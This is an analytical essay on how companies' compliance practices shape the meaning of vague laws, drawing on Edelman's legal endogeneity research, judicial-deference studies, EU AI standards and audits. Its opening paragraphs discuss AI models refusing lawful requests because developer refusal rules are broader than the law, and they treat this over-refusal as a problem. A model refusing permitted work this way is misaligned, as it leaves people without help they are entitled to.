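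Developers would also find this behaviour harder to test. An assessor with a bank of questions can decide in advance which ones the model should refuse. If the right answer depends on the user's location, the purpose of the request and a disputed reading of a statute, the assessor may need a lawyer for every question. According to Kolt and colleagues, most existing evaluations measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether models obey the law while doing other work.

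Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum that would complement other safeguards. A model might therefore still refuse lawful requests under its developer's own rules. Legal alignment would reduce over-refusal only if the developer also removed refusal categories that are broader than the law, such as a ban on every email that impersonates a bank. The developer would then have to rely on the model to tell a security trainer from a criminal, and might be liable when it failed.

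## How company practice changes what the law is taken to mean

A court deciding whether that developer was liable for the fraud would probably ask what precautions it had taken. The developer could produce a usage policy, test results and an auditor's certificate. If the court accepted these without asking whether they prevented fraud, the developer's own idea of compliance would become part of what the law requires.

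Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called this process legal endogeneity. Something is endogenous if it arises inside the system it affects. In her theory, the organisations that have to obey a vague law help determine what it means. She based the theory on US employment law, which has banned discrimination since 1964 without specifying which policies or offices employers should set up.

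### From a vague law to a defence in court

Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) follows this process from the statute to the workplace and back to the courts. The process starts with ambiguity in the statute. Title VII prohibits employers from discriminating but doesn't specify how they can show that they haven't.

Personnel managers and lawyers then tell executives how serious the risk is and what to do about it. They might recommend a grievance procedure, which lets employees complain inside the company, as protection against lawsuits. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999), which uses grievance procedures as its case study, calls such advice a "rational myth". This is a plausible story about the right solution, which companies act on before anyone has shown that it works. A grievance procedure is an especially plausible solution because it resembles a court.

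Other employers copy the procedure, and an employer without it begins to look careless. Edelman argued in 1992 that such policies can signal attention to the law while managers behave much as before.

Inside the company, legal aims gradually turn into management aims. If an employee complains that a supervisor never promotes Black staff, the personnel department may treat this as poor communication between two people and offer mediation. A diversity programme may come to cover differences in style of dress as well as race.

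Finally, the policies reach the courts. The employer's lawyer points to the grievance procedure, and an employee who didn't use it looks unreasonable. Many judges have led or represented large organisations, so they know such procedures well and may take them as a sign of fairness. Once judges do this, the procedure protects the employer, as the advisers who recommended it said it would, and this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

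### Judicial deference from 1965 to 1999

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step, using a random sample of 1,024 employment discrimination opinions from federal trial and appeal courts between 1965 and 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. A judge "deferred" to one of these by using it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not.

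*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a New York case from 2000 in which an employee accused her immediate supervisor of harassment. The company's policy told her to report harassment to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court ruled for the company anyway, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges can also examine whether a company follows its own rules. In a 1986 case, a power company said that its rule against employing relatives prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court ruled in her favour. It found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her would not have broken it.

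Deference became more common. In the trial courts, it occurred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the researchers found none before 1980 but found it in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. These are shares of all opinions, so part of the rise may have come from employers having more policies to cite rather than from judges examining each policy less carefully.

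Krieger and colleagues then used the same sample to see who won. For each policy a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case fell by about two-thirds. An employee who would otherwise have had a 50% chance would have a 25% chance if the judge deferred to one policy, and a 10% chance if the judge deferred to two. When a judge examined a policy and found it adequate, the odds fell by about 70%, only slightly more than when a judge deferred to a policy without examining it.

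The effect was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. On the study's political scale, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), each policy a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning by about 80% if the judge scored −0.5 and by about half if the judge scored 0.5. Krieger and colleagues suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by anything that looks like due process.

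Two findings count against the explanation that judges decide for the employer first and mention its policies afterwards. The pattern held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, so it does not come from a few judges who both dislike plaintiffs and cite policies. It was just as strong in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a disparate-treatment case without a trial. Judges may not draw inferences against the employee at that stage, so citing a policy would be a poor way to disguise a decision made on other grounds.

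Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that an employee with a weak case may also have a lawyer who never challenges the policy, leaving the judge little to examine. Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot prove cause and effect, but argue that employers who read the opinions will learn the same lesson either way.

### Which compliance structures changed outcomes

Deference would do little harm if the policies worked. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined seven common programmes at 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Medium-sized and large private employers must send the federal government annual figures on their staff by race, sex and type of job. The researchers combined these figures with a survey of when each workplace had started and ended each programme.

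They compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year, so the results can't simply reflect employers that always cared more about diversity. The table shows the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
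| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking groups | +8% | – | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

The three programmes at the top each make a person or group responsible for setting goals and checking progress. Training and evaluations, which try to change how individual managers think, did the least good. They worked better at workplaces where somebody was also responsible for the results. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training, while only 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

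Even the best effects were modest. At an employer with the sample's average workforce, a committee would raise white women's share of management jobs from about 22% to 25%, and black women's from 1.4% to 1.8%. The figures also can't show whether these managers had any power, because the federal category for managers covers everyone above first-line supervisors.

A committee may get some credit for changes that had other causes. If a new chief executive appoints a committee and also starts promoting more women, the effects of both will be attributed to the committee in a before-and-after comparison of the workplace. Kalev and colleagues allowed for several such influences, including lawsuits and the make-up of top management, but could not measure an executive's determination to promote women.

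The results refine Edelman's theory. A compliance office that a company creates in response to a vague law can be more than symbolic, and this seems to depend on whether it has a goal, regular figures and enough authority to act on them. A judge who knows only that the office exists cannot tell whether it is symbolic.

### How companies' readings of AI law become official

The judges Edelman studied gradually came to accept company practice. EU legislators chose to give it a role, because harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity to any provider that follows them, and companies help write those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, counted about 140 members of the joint committee on AI in January 2025, more than half of whom worked for companies or consultancies. The count does not show who wrote which clause, and national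 standards bodies vote on the drafts. But drafting takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay an employee to attend them all, while a small charity usually can't. AI companies also helped draft China's technical standard on refusals.

Krawiec (2019), in *Let's Talk*, applied Edelman's theory to financial regulation and distinguished lobbying before a law is passed from shaping its meaning afterwards by interpreting and applying it. A seat on a standards committee gives a company a way to shape the law's meaning after it passes, with an advantage over ordinary interpretation because the resulting standard can bind the authorities.

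The presumption is more limited than US judges' deference, because authorities can rebut it and it covers only the requirements the document addresses. For example, EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management but not the accuracy of its CV-sorting program. Edelman's theory predicts that a court may still treat good quality management as a sign of general care. Nobody can test that prediction until the high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

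For the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, the Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the drafts, and the model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The experts finished the Code in July 2025.

Company practice still influenced the Code. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. The Code's safety chapter now asks providers of the most advanced models to write a similar framework, and California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish one. The companies' approach may have been a good one, but legislators and experts had few alternatives to compare it with.

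Audits offer a third route. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools but sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects one group at 60% of the rate of another can truthfully say it has complied. If a rejected applicant later sues for discrimination, the employer's lawyer can present the audit much as earlier lawyers would have presented a grievance procedure. Krieger and colleagues cite experiments from 2013 in which white and male participants considered a company fairer if it had diversity programmes, even when they also read facts showing it had disadvantaged minorities or women. A certificate for an AI system might have a similar effect.

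Regulators can also adopt company practice by referring to it. The AI Act, for example, ties accuracy to the state of the art, which providers largely create. Such a standard can push weak companies to catch up with strong ones. But if every vendor of CV-sorting software tests only PDF files, a court that looks to industry practice will conclude that testing PDF files is enough. Custom can also set numerical thresholds, as it did with the 0.10 and 0.25 triggers that banks use to detect drift.

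### The case for letting companies interpret

Legal scholars of the new-governance school take a more hopeful view of the same process. They propose that regulators set broad goals and let companies work out how to reach them, provided the companies report the results. The regulator compares the reports and asks more of every company once some have shown what is possible, so a vague duty becomes more precise with experience.

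Their main argument is that companies know things regulators don't. In 2001 the law professor Susan Sturm gave the example of the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, where a task force analysed the gap between men's and women's careers, recommended remedies and set up systems to monitor the results. An official writing a rule in Washington could not have known at which stage the firm was losing women. Similarly, the engineers who build a language model are likely to be the first to discover that a filter blocks harmless questions about medicine.

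Kalev and colleagues' findings give this view some support, because the committees that worked best did roughly what Deloitte's task force did. The view also gets some support from the privacy officers who said that an unpredictable regulator had given them a voice in design.

Financial regulation is the hardest case for the school. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let five large investment banks calculate their capital with their own models if they volunteered for its supervision. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had been sold, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the SEC had closed the programme. The SEC's chairman concluded that voluntary regulation does not work.

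Cristie Ford, a new-governance scholar, examined this programme and the Basel II rules in a paper written after the crisis. Ford (2009) asks whether new governance can replace existing legal structures or only complement them. In a 2010 article on securities regulation, Ford still defended broad principles over detailed rules, but set conditions. Ford argued that regulators need enough staff, information and expertise to stand up to the industry, and must deal with the complexity of its products. The discussion must also include people without a stake in the industry, to check conflicts of interest and groupthink.

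According to Krawiec, Edelman's process takes hold when the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear measure of its outcomes, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants stand between the law and the people who apply it. These conditions are compatible with Ford's. A regulator that can measure outcomes and has the staff to question a company's lawyers can learn from the company without simply adopting its views. The main disagreement is about how often such regulators exist.

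All of Krawiec's conditions now hold for high-risk AI in the EU, where providers have no technical standard on accuracy and depend on lawyers, auditors and consultants to interpret open-ended duties. Ford's conditions could still be met before December 2027, but that would mainly require public spending on staff.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Official guidance is the easiest remedy. It reduces ambiguity for companies and courts by specifying what an adequate policy contains. In the New York harassment case, the EEOC had already published guidelines on complaint procedures, and the employee showed that her employer's procedure fell short of them, but the court dismissed the guidelines as non-binding. Agencies can also easily withdraw guidance, as the CFPB did with its circulars on credit refusals, or weaken it, as US bank supervisors did with SR 26-2. Guidance therefore helps most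 when a statute requires courts to take it into account.

Regulatory sandboxes put the new-governance idea into practice, because the authority sees how a system works and can say what it thinks the duty requires. Under the AI Act, the authority must write an exit report on what the provider did and learned, and other authorities must take this report "positively into account" when they assess the system. It is too early to tell whether AI Act sandboxes improve systems. The exit report could become another document that people accept without reading closely, particularly since the public can see it only if both the provider and the authority agree. If the authority published at least its interpretation of the law, competitors and critics could challenge it, and the next provider would not have to ask the same question.

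Outcome reporting addresses Krawiec's second condition. Kalev and colleagues could find that training did little only because employers had filed workforce figures for three decades. Numerical goals can help even when companies miss them. In a study of 3,091 federal contractors described by Kalev and colleagues, the economist Jonathan Leonard found that employers' hiring goals for white women, black women and black men had positive effects, although virtually no employer reached its goals. For a hiring tool, the equivalent would be a yearly report of how many people in each group applied, passed the screening and were hired. A company can try to improve these figures without improving its decisions, but it is harder to satisfy a reporting requirement with paperwork alone than to show that a policy exists.

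Outside testing brings in someone who did not design the system and does not profit from its approval. Kalev and colleagues' models provide some indirect evidence of its effect. After a government contractor's first federal compliance review, in which officials examined its employment practices, the odds of a manager being a white woman or a black man rose by about 8%. The odds for black women did not clearly change. In banking, the European Central Bank's review of German banks uncovered losses that the banks' own checks had missed. Public officials carried out both reviews. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be less demanding, because the company can hire someone else next year.

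Lawsuits had a larger effect than compliance reviews for white women, whose odds rose by about 15% after an employer's first discrimination suit. The odds for black women and black men rose by less than 5%. After a complaint to the EEOC, the odds rose slightly for black men, with no clear change for the others. The comparison is rough because these were background variables in a study of diversity programmes, but it suggests that employers respond more when they may have to defend their conduct in detail.

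That depends on judges examining the substance of a policy. In Krieger and colleagues' sample, judges deferred to about as many policies as they examined, and found nearly half of those they examined inadequate. The policies they accepted without examination were probably better on average, since employees' lawyers would have attacked the worst ones, but some would surely have failed if judges had examined them. When a judge did find a policy inadequate, the employee usually won at least part of the case.

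Krieger and colleagues advise judges to give a policy's existence no weight until they have examined its quality and how the employer applied it. A judge faced with a bias audit could ask which applicants the auditor tested, whether the employer used the same cut-off score as the audit, and what the employer did about any gap. The power company's rule against employing relatives failed because somebody had compared it with how the company treated men. To make the same comparison, a rejected applicant would need the tool's scores for other applicants, which the employer or its vendor usually holds.
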